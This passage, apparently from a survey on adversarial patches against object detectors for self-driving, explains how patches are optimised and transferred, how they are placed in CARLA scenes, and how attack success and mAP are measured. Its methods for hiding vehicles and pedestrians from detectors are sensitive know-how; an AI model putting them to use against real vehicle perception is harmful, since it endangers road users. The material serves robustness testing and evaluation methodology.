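If the nearest printable red is 0.85 and the patch has a red of 1.0, that pixel adds 0.15 to the score. Brown and colleagues did not use such a term, and suggested that its absence might explain why their printed patch did worse against a phone app than in digital tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* treats the score mainly as a constraint that keeps the patch printable, rather than as a way to strengthen the attack.

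Both penalties conflict with the attack objective. For example, a plain grey square has no variation and is easy to print, but it has no adversarial pattern. Thys and colleagues chose the weights of the two penalties by experiment.

### Making a patch work on unseen detectors

A pattern tuned to one detector's weights may have little effect on another. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign poster, made for YOLO v2, transferred better. It hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, compared with 72.5% outdoors for YOLO v2.

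More varied training scenes may help a patch transfer to other detectors. Wang and colleagues optimised their clothing pattern on YOLOv5 and reported success rates of 79.3% on YOLOv8 and 80.9% on YOLO26, but only 19% to 40% on four detectors that find objects from a text description. Some of the transfer results need checking, because the figures for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR are identical to those in the paper's white-box table.

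A more direct approach is to optimise the patch on several detectors at once, as Zhu and colleagues did in the transfer test described earlier. Their method, AdvAD, published in April 2026, uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. Its loss for each detector is

L = L(objectness) × L(class) + 2.5 × L(total variation)

where L(objectness) is the average objectness of the boxes and L(class) measures how far the predicted labels are from a target label. (They don't specify which label they used.) Because the first two terms are multiplied, a very low objectness makes the product small whatever the label.

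The optimiser then minimises a weighted sum of the two detectors' losses. Both weights start at 0.5. In each round, the software reduces the weight on the larger loss more, then rescales both weights to add up to 1. For example, if the first-round losses are 0.6 and 0.2 and the step size for the weights is 0.1, the weights fall to 0.44 and 0.48, which become about 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. This stops the detector that is harder to fool from dominating the optimisation.

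AdvAD also uses patch cutout. In some rounds, the software replaces a random square of the patch with a plain colour before pasting the patch into the image. The rest of the patch then has to fool the detector without that square, so the attack can't depend on a few pixels.

Zhu and colleagues tested these components by removing them one at a time. The table shows each detector's mAP, where a lower value means a stronger attack. SSD is the only detector not used in the optimisation.

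| Version of AdvAD | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Without adaptive weights | 23.9% | 29.7% | 32.2% |
| Without patch cutout | 23.8% | 29.9% | 33.1% |
| Without class loss | 23.3% | 34.2% | 30.3% |
| Without total variation | 25.0% | 37.8% | 31.9% |

They conclude that every component helps, but the evidence for transfer is weak. On SSD, cutout improved the attack by 1.0 percentage point and adaptive weighting by only 0.1. The attack on SSD was stronger without the class loss, which fits Thys and colleagues' finding that objectness alone worked best. The smoothness penalty helped mainly against Faster R-CNN.

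Differences of a few tenths of a point could also be due to chance, since Zhu and colleagues give only one figure for each version. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated one of their optimisations with ten random seeds, the success rate varied by up to 3.75%, though this was a different measure on a different detector.

The evidence for using two surrogates is stronger. A rival patch optimised on YOLOv5 alone left SSD with an mAP of 37.5%, compared with 32.1% for AdvAD, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

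Adding more surrogates doesn't always make a patch much more effective. When Zhu and colleagues added SSD as a third surrogate, SSD's mAP fell only from 32.1% to 30.7%, whereas a patch optimised on just YOLOv5 and SSD had lowered it to 21.0%. The detectors' gradients may conflict. If brightening a pixel would reduce one detector's loss and darkening it would reduce another's, the two changes cancel out.

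In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with images from CARLA and a pattern covering the surface of a 3D object. They measured how similar two detectors' gradients were, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Surrogate detectors with nearly identical gradients add little information, while those with very different gradients work against each other. They therefore chose detectors between these extremes and adjusted conflicting gradients before combining them.

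Zhu and colleagues also tested AdvAD in CARLA, placing the patch on the back and sides of trucks, whose flat panels suit a rectangular pattern. They published example images with misplaced boxes and false detections and wrote that the attack caused a larger drop in mAP, but they gave no mAP figures for the simulator. All of AdvAD's measured results come from patches pasted onto ordinary photographs.

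## How is the patch put into the simulated scene, and does the method change the result?

A finished patch is a grid of colour values, which a tester can put into a CARLA scene in two ways. In compositing, CARLA draws the scene and other software pastes the patch onto the image. In engine rendering, the tester loads the patch into the simulator as the surface of a billboard, truck or sign, and CARLA draws it with the rest of the scene. The choice affects how the patch appears in the detector's input and whether the attacker can calculate the gradients needed to optimise it.

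### Compositing with a green screen

Armory's CARLA datasets are made for compositing, which has five steps:

1. CARLA draws the scene with a plain green panel where the patch will go.
2. Software finds the pixel coordinates of the panel's four corners.
3. The software warps the patch so that its corners land on the panel's corners.
4. It adjusts the patch's colours to the light at that spot.
5. It restores anything that stands in front of the panel, such as a passing car, so that the patch appears to be behind it.

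The warp in step 3 is a homography, the rule that describes how a flat surface looks from a different angle. A point (x, y) on the patch lands at the point (u, v) in the image, where

u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The same eight numbers, a to h, apply to the whole patch. Each corner gives two equations, one for u and one for v, so four corners are just enough to solve for all eight. An error in one corner therefore distorts the whole patch.

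For step 4, the software must estimate how the scene's light changes colours. Suppose the panel's green is 0.8 in full light but 0.4 in the image because the panel is in shade. A simple version of the software would then halve the patch's colour values, so a red of 0.9 would become 0.45. Hingun applied the same idea to photographs of real traffic signs.

Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* describes the dataset for DAPRICOT, the Armory test in which the patch must pass for an everyday object. Each image has one green screen in the shape of a diamond, rectangle or octagon, and each example groups three camera angles of the same scene. The dataset has 1,215 images, one for each combination of 15 scenes, three shapes, three distances, three heights and three angles.

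The main advantage of compositing is that CARLA has to draw each scene only once, and every research team can then attack the same images without running the simulator. Warping and recolouring are also simple arithmetic, so software can calculate gradients through them. Armory lists one baseline attack that uses a differentiable version of this transformation, and another, based on Robust DPatch, that uses a non-differentiable one.

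A pasted patch shows only the lighting effects that somebody has programmed. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Liu and colleagues used three methods to put a patch on a shaded pavement in CARLA. The plainly pasted patch had no shadow on it. The patch with DAPRICOT's colour correction blended in better but still had visible flaws. The third patch, which CARLA rendered, had the same shadows and reflections as the objects around it. Liu and colleagues compared the three by eye and did not measure whether the detector's errors differed.

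### Drawing the patch with the engine

In a game engine, every object has a texture, a flat image wrapped around its surface. A UV map sets which point of the texture goes on each point of the object. When the patch is the texture, the engine automatically applies sunlight, shadow, fog and reflections to it, and a pedestrian who walks in front hides it.

Early versions of CARLA made it difficult to insert a patch, because users could add only objects from the simulator's own library. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes changing the source code of version 0.8.2 to add blank canvases at chosen places in the town. While the simulator ran, it fetched an image from a small web server and laid it over each canvas. The researchers could therefore try a new pattern, such as two painted lines at a different angle, without rebuilding the simulator.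 Liu and colleagues' tool similarly streams the patch onto a green panel already in the scene.

Flat, rectangular patches are the easiest to apply, and Zhu and colleagues projected theirs onto the trucks' panels as flat planes. An engine can use the UV map to wrap a pattern around a curved object, which DAPRICOT's method cannot do.

Rendering the patch in the engine can also change how it looks. In *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues note that Unreal on Windows automatically converts brightness values to sRGB, the standard encoding for screens, but on a Linux server without a display it saves them unconverted. Unless the tester forces the conversion, the same patch in the same scene looks darker on the server.

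### Why a game engine gives no gradients

Machine-learning libraries record each operation between the patch and the loss so they can work backwards to compute the gradient. A game engine keeps no such record and outputs only the finished image. Some of its operations would also give useless gradients. For example, the engine rounds each colour to one of 256 levels, so a tiny change in the patch usually leaves the image unchanged, and the calculated gradient is zero.

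The attacker could instead change one colour value at a time, rendering the scene again after each change to see how the loss changes. But a patch of 150 by 300 pixels has 135,000 colour values. Even at ten renders a second, a single optimisation step would take almost four hours.

One solution is to search a much smaller set of patterns. Wu, Ning and colleagues did this in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) to hide cars from Light-Head R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN. They used only the scores the detector returned and had no access to its weights. Their pattern covered the whole car except the windows and tyres, so it was more like a paint job than a patch.

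CARLA's car textures measure 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, far too large to search, so Wu and colleagues searched patterns of only 16 by 16 pixels. They enlarged each pixel into a solid square block and repeated the result to fill the texture. The search began with 100 random patterns. The software kept the best, changed their colours slightly at random, rendered the car from 16 viewpoints and ran the detector on the images. If a change lowered the average score, the next changes went in the same direction. Based on their settings, the search tested at least 1,600 patterns, which required more than 25,000 rendered images.

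They then tested the best patterns from 96 viewpoints, some farther away than any used in the search. The detector found a plain black car in 91% of these images.

| Size of each block | Copies of the pattern | Cars detected, random pattern | Cars detected, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 64 pixels | 4 | 71% | 51% |
| 32 pixels | 16 | 57% | 39% |
| 16 pixels | 64 | 59% | 47% |

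The best pattern cut detection by 52 percentage points, but 100 random patterns with the same blocks cut it by an average of 34, so most of the drop came from painting the car in bright mosaic squares. Part of the remaining 18 points may come from selection, since the search started from the best random patterns. The sharp edges of the blocks mattered. When Wu and colleagues enlarged random patterns smoothly, which blurred them, the detector still found the car in 88% of images.

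Another solution is to train a second neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, then take gradients from the imitation. Wu and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier attack of this kind without its code, but could not make it work. Their imitation was accurate only for a small range of colours. After a few steps, the optimiser still fooled the imitation but no longer fooled the real detector.

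A third approach draws only the attacked object outside the simulator's engine. *ACTIVE* (2023) describes two car camouflage methods, DAS and FCA, that draw the car with a differentiable renderer and attach it to a background from CARLA. This is compositing with a three-dimensional object, and the car's lighting doesn't come from the scene. When Phute and colleagues drew a car with the FCA texture in Unreal for *ALLUDE*, the detector DETR still detected it easily in clear midday light. The attack may have failed because the renderer changed or because FCA targets a different detector, YOLOv3.

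### Putting the engine in the optimisation loop

An experiment published in November 2024 separated the effect of rendering from the choice of detector. The researchers recreated 20 scenes from a GARD evaluation in CARLA and attacked a Faster R-CNN detector. Without an attack, the detector's AP50, the average precision when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, was about 44%.

A patch was first optimised without the engine, and CARLA then drew it in the scenes. AP50 fell only to 38.73%. A tester who ran only this test might conclude that the detector was fairly robust.

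They then put CARLA into the optimisation loop, using a technique called the straight-through estimator. In each round, the real but non-differentiable process produces the image, and a simpler process stands in for it when the software works backwards. Let C(p) be the image that CARLA draws with patch p, and let L be the loss that the detector gives for that image. The gradient that the attacker wants is

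effect of p on L = (effect of the image on L) × (effect of p on the image)

The software can calculate the first factor, because the detector is a neural network. CARLA doesn't supply the second. The attacker therefore borrows it from a simple differentiable renderer, R:

∂L/∂p ≈ ∂L/∂C(p) × ∂R(p)/∂p

The basic straight-through estimator doesn't need a renderer. It treats the unknown process as if it copied every pixel unchanged, so the second factor is 1. This works when the process only changes colours and leaves each pixel in place. But on a billboard seen at an angle, a pixel of the patch can land almost anywhere in the image, or share an image pixel with several neighbours. The simple renderer tracks which parts of the patch affect which parts of the image.

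Suppose one colour value of the patch is 0.60, but the billboard is in shade and CARLA draws that point at 0.20. At 0.20, the detector's loss rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness. In CARLA's shade, the image brightens by about a third of any change in the patch, so the true gradient is about 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17. The simple renderer assumes stronger light and uses 0.8 instead of 0.33, so the estimated gradient is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. This is more than twice the true value, but it has the right sign, and the simple update rule in the previous section uses only the sign.

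An attacker who leaves CARLA out makes a more serious error, because they would calculate the detector's response to a pixel at 0.60, a brightness that never appears in the rendered scene. At that brightness the loss might fall as the pixel gets brighter, and the optimiser would then move the colour the wrong way.

With CARLA's images in the forward pass and the simple renderer in the backward pass, the patch cut AP50 to zero.

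| Patch, as drawn by CARLA | AP50 |
|---|---|
| None | about 44% |
| Optimised without the engine | 38.73% |
| Optimised with the engine in the loop | 0% |
| Optimised with the engine in the loop, barely visible | 4.22% |

Most physical patches are bright and conspicuous, but the patch in the last row is barely visible because no colour value could change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. It still harmed detection far more than the patch optimised outside the engine. Shade or glare can easily hide a 3% change, so the optimisation has to account for the scene's actual lighting.

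The experiment used only 20 scenes and one detector, and we can't tell from AP50 alone whether the detector missed the objects or found them but also produced many false boxes. But the gap between 38.73% and 0% is too large to attribute to a lucky choice of scenes, since both patches were tested on the same ones.

*UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into general software. Unreal draws the images, and Mitsuba, a differentiable ray tracer, supplies the gradients for the object's texture. Before the attack starts, the software copies the positions of the camera and the attacked object in every frame from Unreal into Mitsuba, converting between the two programs' coordinate systems. It can also draw the object in plain white in Mitsuba so the user can check that the two versions line up. In each round of the attack, the software puts the new texture back into Unreal,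 which redraws the scene.

With UNDREAM, an attack on DETR that could change colours without limit reduced mAP from 100% to 6.9% on the software's example scenes. In a picture of a sphere attacked this way, only the side facing the camera has changed much, because the optimiser gets no information about surfaces the camera never sees. The paper also illustrates a patch that fails once it is in the simulation, which Phute and colleagues attribute to lighting and materials that the optimisation ignored. They didn't compare scores for the two kinds of patch, so the November 2024 experiment is better evidence of how much the engine matters.

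### CARLA-GeAR: patched datasets on demand

Most researchers want image datasets with patches already in place rather than a new rendering method. *CARLA-GEAR* (spelled CARLA-GeAR earlier), by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, describes a tool that generates such datasets automatically for four vision tasks, including object detection and depth estimation from a single image.

The user writes a few configuration files that set the task, the town, the random seed, the number of other vehicles and pedestrians, and the patch, if there is one. For a billboard attack, the files also set the billboard's position and the area around it where the camera car and traffic may appear. For each image, the tool clears the previous traffic, places the camera car and new traffic at random within those limits, and saves the camera image with its ground-truth boxes. In a truck attack, the truck appears at a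 random place in the town, with the camera car at a varying distance behind it.

Making a patch for a new scene takes two passes through the simulator. In the first pass, CARLA-GeAR collects 100 training images and 50 validation images with no patch. The attacker optimises the patch on these images outside the simulator. In the second pass, the tool loads the finished patch into CARLA and renders 50 test images, so the patch has the same light and shadow as the rest of the street.

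The optimisation follows *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, which studies patches against software that labels every pixel of an image. Its "scene-specific" attack uses the exact positions of the camera and the billboard to project the digital patch into each training image. CARLA-GeAR saves these positions with every image, so the attack can calculate where the patch's corners fall without having to look for a green panel. This makes the geometry accurate, but the engine still doesn't render the lighting on the patch during optimisation.

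The published collection has ten attack situations: six with one billboard, three with two, and one with a truck. In their preliminary tests, Nesti and colleagues used billboards of 3.7 by 7.4 metres with a patch of 150 by 300 pixels, so each pixel of the pattern is about 2.5 cm across. Generating a set of 50 images took about eight minutes on a machine with an ordinary graphics card. Optimising the patches is the slow part, so the researchers also offer datasets with patches made in advance.

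For object detection, mAP fell only slightly in all of these situations, although Nesti and colleagues write that the patches always had a visible effect on the detector's output. They attribute the small drop to the metric, and a later section examines what mAP can miss. But their method could also explain it. They optimised the patches outside the engine and scored them inside it, a combination that lowered AP50 by only about five points in the November 2024 experiment. Patches optimised with CARLA in the loop might have lowered mAP much more on the same billboards.

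The tool is also limited to flat patches, and the published attacks are all white-box and untargeted. It has to estimate which objects are visible in each image, and Nesti and colleagues warn that the resulting labels are often too detailed. A detector may therefore score lower for missing a distant or half-hidden car, even without a patch.

### When compositing makes an attack look too strong

The results so far suggest that ignoring the engine makes attacks look weaker than they could be. In *ALLUDE* (July 2026), Phute and colleagues argue that compositing can also have the opposite effect. If the recorded corners of the green panel are wrong by a couple of pixels, and by a different amount in each frame, the pasted patch changes its appearance as the video plays, which a printed poster could not do. They conclude that such tests overestimate attacks and underestimate defences.

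In July 2023, poloclub's *Homography-based Method to Compute Green Screen Coordinates* documented coordinate errors in the videos that Armory uses to test multi-object tracking. In some frames, the recorded corners of the green screen did not stay fixed in the virtual world, so a patch pasted onto them appeared to move. The group's program takes one frame with accurate corners and uses homographies to calculate the corners in all the others. poloclub is a research group at Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers behind UNDREAM and ALLUDE also work.

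A small error matters more when the panel is farther away. An error of two pixels is 1% of the panel's width when the panel is 200 pixels wide in the camera image, but 10% when it is far away and only 20 pixels wide. On a patch with 300 columns, a 10% error shifts the pattern by 30 columns at the affected corner.

The error may not always help the attacker. If the attacker optimises the patch for the correct position, a shift should usually weaken it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' fixed patch, for example, lost most of its effect when moved by a single pixel. The attacker benefits when the optimisation uses the same faulty corners as the test. The attacker can then fit the pattern to each distortion, or use frames in which the patch spills over the edge of its panel and covers part of a nearby object. Armory's attackers do optimise on the supplied coordinates, so the concern is reasonable,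 but neither poloclub nor the main text of *ALLUDE* reports how much the scores change when the corners are corrected.

Both groups of findings can be true, because they concern different stages of the test. The November 2024 patch was weak because the optimiser had used different images from those the detector later received. In a purely composited test, the optimiser and the detector get the same images, including the same mistakes, so the patch can look strong even if it would fail on a rendered billboard.

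| Images used to optimise the patch | Images used to score it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Composited | Composited | The patch exploits pasting errors, and the attack looks too strong |
| Composited | Drawn by CARLA | The patch is badly suited to the scene's light, and the detector looks too robust |
| Drawn by CARLA | Drawn by CARLA | The estimated gradients miss a stronger pattern |

A tester who has only a composited result can check it with little extra work by loading the finished patch into CARLA and scoring it again in the same scenes. If the attack still works, it did not depend on the pasting errors. If it fails, the tester has to optimise a new patch with CARLA rendering it during the optimisation before concluding that the detector is safe.

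## How is attack success counted?

Many patch studies summarize their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. Studies differ in what they count as a case and as a success, so an attack with a 60% ASR in one paper can be weaker than an attack with a 40% ASR in another.

### Four quantities with the same name

For a video of one target, such as a stop sign, the simplest measure is the share of frames in which the detector misses it:

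frame ASR = frames in which the detector misses the target / all frames

Eykholt and colleagues used this formula for their stop-sign attack, and *Seeing isn't Believing* uses it too. The formula does not define a miss. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues displayed patches on screens attached to a parked car and filmed it from a quarter circle around it. They counted a success whenever YOLO v2 did not detect a "car", even if it detected a "truck" instead, and reached a success rate of 80%. Because a self-driving car might react to a truck much as it does to a car, they then optimised new patches and counted a success only when the detector found no car, bus or truck. The best rate under this stricter rule was 72%.

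Street scenes usually contain several targets, so other studies count objects:

object ASR = real objects with no valid match / all real objects

Attack success can be counted as the share of objects left without a valid match, meaning a box with the right label, enough overlap and enough confidence. This rate depends on the mix of objects in the scene. If a patch hides nine of ten distant cars and neither of two near ones, the rate is 9/12, or 75%, even though the detector still finds the two near cars, which matter most. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) therefore gives separate rates for small, medium and large objects. Some studies count whole images instead of objects, as in the "practical attack success rate" of *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025).

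If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the measure is

targeted ASR = cases in which the detector gives the attacker's chosen label / all cases

Attack success rates are usually much lower when the detector must report the attacker's chosen label than when any error counts. *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on a defence, tested three undefended detectors on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. On average, the detectors reported a false object at the patch in 42.4% of cases when any label counted, but in only 8.2% when the label had to be the attacker's.

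Researchers also have to decide whether an attack succeeds only if the correct label disappears. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) requires this for attacks that alter a label, whereas under the APRICOT rule a new box is enough. If a pedestrian's T-shirt made the detector report a false stop sign while it still reported the person, the attack would count as a success only under the APRICOT rule. Armory's *Measurement Overview* describes scoring targeted attacks twice, once against the true labels and once against the attacker's labels. A detector that reports "traffic light" when the attacker wanted "stop sign" has made an error, but not the one that the attack needed to succeed.

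The fourth quantity concerns timing. Many driving systems track objects from frame to frame and can tolerate a few scattered misses, so a long run of misses is more dangerous than the same number spread over a drive. For a window of n consecutive frames,

window ASR = most successes in any n consecutive frames / n

*Seeing isn't Believing* uses a window of n = 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds of video. In its outdoor tests on YOLOv3, all but one style of sticker succeeded in more than half of all frames and in at least 93% of the frames in the best window.

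The best window is the attacker's most favourable stretch, chosen after the drive, and a shorter window makes a high score easier. With n = 1, a single success gives 100%. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, uses n = 50 because most of its simulated drives ended within 100 frames. (Even scores near 100% rarely made its simulated cars run the stop sign.)

A window can also include frames where the attack fails. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), which tests vision-language driving models, measures the longest unbroken run of successes instead. Suppose a detector misses the car in 50 of 100 frames, giving a frame ASR of 50%. If it misses every second frame, the longest run is one frame and the best 50-frame window scores 50%. If it misses the first 50 frames in a row, the longest run is 50 frames and the best window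 scores 100%.

A few studies define attack success by what the car does. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example, count a success only if the false stop sign brings the simulated car to a complete stop.

### Armory's four rates

A single success rate can combine several kinds of error. Armory Library's *metrics package* separates them into four measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| True positive rate | real objects found with the correct label / all real objects |
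| Misclassification rate | real objects found with a wrong label / all real objects |
| Disappearance rate | 1 − true positive rate − misclassification rate |
| Hallucinations per image | predicted boxes that match no real object / images |

By default, the detector has found an object if one of its boxes has a confidence score above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the object. A hallucination is a box with a confidence score above 0.5 but an IoU below 0.5 with every real object.

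Suppose an image contains ten objects. The detector labels six correctly, mislabels one, misses three, and reports four boxes where there is nothing. The true positive rate is 60%, the misclassification rate 10%, the disappearance rate 30%, and the number of hallucinations four. The three rates always add up to 100%, but the number of hallucinations is a count with no upper limit, so it can't be added to them.

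Armory's "disappearance" category includes some objects that the detector still finds. In the first section's example, a box 20 pixels too far to the side of a pedestrian had an IoU of 0.33. Armory would count that pedestrian as having disappeared and the box as a hallucination, even though the detector reports a person in nearly the right place. A drop in confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 also counts as a disappearance. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) separates out some of these cases, calling an attack a partial success if the remaining box covers less than half of the person and a full success only if there is no box.

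A second accurate box around the same pedestrian is a false positive, but it isn't a hallucination under Armory's definition because it overlaps a real object.

Armory Library calculates the rates for each image and averages them by default, so an image with one object counts as much as an image with nine. If the detector misses the only object in one image and finds all nine in another, the average disappearance rate is 50%, although the detector missed only one of the ten objects.

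Detectors also miss objects when there is no patch, so none of these rates alone measures the attack's effect. Armory therefore calculates them for both clean and attacked images. Later sections use its measurements from CARLA.

### Confidence thresholds

Raising the confidence threshold makes an object easier to hide, as the optimisation example showed, and a false object harder to create. For hiding attacks, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a threshold of 0.25, half of Armory's default.

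*DisPatch* uses a different threshold for each goal. In its tests with a printed patch worn by a person, the attack succeeds if no box has both a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of frames against YOLOv3, depending on the lighting, and in 36% to 43% against Faster R-CNN. Because the confidence threshold is 0.9, some of the people counted as hidden may still have had boxes with scores of 0.8.

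On APRICOT, a false object counts as a successful attack if its confidence is above 0.3 and its IoU with the patch is as little as 0.1. *Segment and Complete* (2021) uses the same thresholds but also requires the attacker's label, which an undefended Faster R-CNN gave in 7.97% of cases.

Both choices in *DisPatch* favour the attacker. That is reasonable for testing a defence, because the defence has to restore a person's score to above 0.9 to count as successful. But it makes the undefended rates a poor estimate of how often a car's software would fail to detect a person.

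### Which frames belong in the denominator?

Suppose a simulated camera records the same 100 frames of a car three times, and the detector finds the car in:

- 80 frames with no patch
- 65 frames with a plain white patch
- 40 frames with an adversarial patch

Suppose also that the frames are nested. The 40 frames are all among the 65, and the 65 are all among the 80. The same recordings then give three success rates:

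| What the rate measures | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| How often the detector misses the car | (100 − 40) / 100 | 60% |
| How often the patch hides a car that the detector would have found | (80 − 40) / 80 | 50% |
| How often the pattern hides a car that the detector would have found behind a white patch | (65 − 40) / 65 | about 38% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 60% is the share of frames in which the driving software receives no detection of the car, but it includes 20 frames in which the detector misses the car even without the patch, perhaps because the car is too far away. A poor detector can therefore make a weak patch look strong. If the detector had found the car in only 45 frames without a patch, the first rate would still be 60%, although the patch would have made a difference in only five frames.

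Another solution is to subtract the detector's failure rate without a patch. Yuan and Zhang call the result "attack gain", which here is 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points. They use it for disappearance attacks but not for targeted ones, where a detector is much less likely to give the attacker's chosen label by accident.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* would also give 40% here. It counts a hidden object as a success only if the detector found that object without the attack, which leaves 40 frames, and it divides by all 100. For attacks that change a label, it divides only by the frames in which the detector originally had the label right. Its rates for hiding and mislabelling are therefore not directly comparable.

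The example assumes that the patch never helps the detector, but in a real test it may occasionally do so. Suppose the patch hides the car in 45 of the 80 frames in which the detector would have found it, but the detector now finds the car in five of the other 20. The total is still 40 detections, so a formula that compares only totals still gives 50%. A frame-by-frame comparison gives 45/80, or 56%.

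Some success rates have a denominator that depends on the attack. *DARTS* (2018), a study of altered traffic signs, divides the number of frames with the attacker's label by the number in which the system detected a sign during the attack. If the system detects the sign in 40 of 100 frames and gives it the attacker's label in 30, the rate is 75%, although only 30% of all frames have that label. This rate is useful for judging how detected signs are labeled, but it leaves out frames in which the system missed the sign.

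*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) shows how excluding frames can raise the success rate. The attacker edits a roadside camera's video, covering pedestrians with background copied from earlier frames, and succeeds only if every pedestrian in the frame vanishes. The calculation reasonably excludes frames in which the detector found nobody before the attack. It also excludes frames for which the attacker had no suitable background to copy. The attack could not work in those frames, so the rate overstates how much of the video an attacker could falsify.

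### How much of the damage does a plain patch do?

In the example, the white patch accounts for 15 of the 40 frames lost, because it covers part of the car. Pavlitskaya and colleagues built this comparison into their success rate:

ASR = average over images of max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

N_adv is the number of objects the detector reports with the adversarial patch, and N_white is the number with a white patch of the same size in the same place. Results did not differ significantly when the comparison patch was another plain colour.

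The formula removes the effect of covering part of the image, but it counts every reported object, real or not. If a patch hides three cars and creates three false ones, its success rate is zero. The max also sets the success rate to zero for any image in which the patch increases the count. For example, suppose the detector reports 10 objects in each of two images with the white patch, then 5 in one and 15 in the other with the adversarial patch. The total hasn't changed, but the average success rate is 25%. These problems should matter less for a patch like theirs, which lowers objectness across the whole image.

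Zhu and colleagues compared their attack, AdvAD, with three control patches on ordinary photographs. They placed each patch at the centre of every detected object and measured mean average precision (mAP), so a lower figure means more damage. The table shows averages over three detectors on two standard photograph collections.

| Patch | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.27% | 45.25% |
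| Grey | 54.24% | 44.39% |
| White | 50.48% | 38.97% |
| Weakest of four rival attacks | 44.30% | 32.83% |
| AdvAD | 28.32% | 22.72% |

On MS-COCO, AdvAD lowers mAP by 22 points more than a white patch does, while the weakest competing attack lowers it by only about six points more. AdvAD's advantage grows to 28 points when the control is random noise. Of the controls, the white patch lowers mAP the most, so it gives the most cautious estimate of an attack's effect. The table has no figures for photographs without a patch, so we can't tell how much covering part of the image lowers mAP by itself.

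In a test inside CARLA, the control had a much larger effect. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patches on a moving car, tested over 400 frames with detectors retrained on CARLA images. Its success rate is (n₀ − n₁) / n₀, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of vehicles detected without and with the patch.

| Detector | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
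|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 75.4% | 86.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 66.8% | 83.3% |

A random pattern achieves most of the 86.5%, so that figure alone greatly overstates the effect of optimising the pattern. With YOLOv5, 24.6% of the original detections remain with the random patch and 13.5% with the adversarial one, so optimisation still reduces the number of remaining detections by about 45%. For YOLOv3 the reduction is about 50%.

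In the same test, a random texture over the car's surface barely lowered average precision, which was still 98.2% for YOLOv5 and 99.3% for YOLOv3. Random colours alone therefore don't explain why the random patch did so much damage, so a control also has to match the attack's shape and position.

Covering the target matters less when the patch is on a billboard, which may not overlap the target at all. If it doesn't, the detector should find the car about as often with a white billboard as with no patch, and the second and third rates in the example should be nearly equal. A control is still useful, because a bright panel could itself change the detector's output.

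### What a success figure must disclose

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know the attacker's goal, the confidence and IoU thresholds, the denominator, the result with a control patch, and the number of frames. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that earlier studies also used inconsistent attack settings and patch positions, which made them hard to compare fairly. They standardised both and reported average precision alongside the success rate.

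The number of frames affects how precise the rate is. If the 80 frames in the example were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. But neighbouring video frames show almost the same scene, so 80 frames from one drive contain much less information than 80 frames from different streets. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* uses a statistical method that accounts for this similarity within each trial. A study should at least report the number of separate drives or scenes as well as the number of frames.

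A complete report of the example could read: "We counted the car as detected when a box labelled 'car' had confidence and IoU both above 0.5. Without a patch, the detector found the car in 80 of 100 frames from one simulated drive. The adversarial patch hid the car in 40 of those 80 frames (50%), and a white patch of the same size and position hid it in 15 (19%)."

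## How is mean average precision calculated, and why is it used to judge the damage?

The success rates in the previous section depend on the confidence threshold at which a box counts as a detection, and most don't count false boxes. Mean average precision (mAP) covers all thresholds and includes false boxes. But it combines several kinds of error in one number, so the same fall in mAP can come from missed cars or from detections of cars that don't exist.

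### Precision and recall along a ranked list

The calculation starts with one class, such as cars, and uses two ratios:

precision = correct boxes / all reported boxes

recall = correct boxes / all real objects

Padilla, Netto and da Silva (2020) describe the trade-off between precision and recall in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*. With a high confidence threshold, a detector reports few false boxes but misses many objects, so precision is high and recall is low. With a lower threshold, it usually finds more objects but also reports more false boxes.

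Average precision (AP) turns this trade-off into a single score for the class. The evaluation software calculates it in five steps:

1. Collect every box labelled "car" in all the test images and sort the boxes by confidence, highest first.
2. Mark each box as correct or false, by matching it against the ground-truth boxes.
3. Go down the list one box at a time, recalculating precision and recall after each box.
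4. Plot precision against recall, which gives the precision-recall curve.
5. Smooth the curve and measure the area under it.

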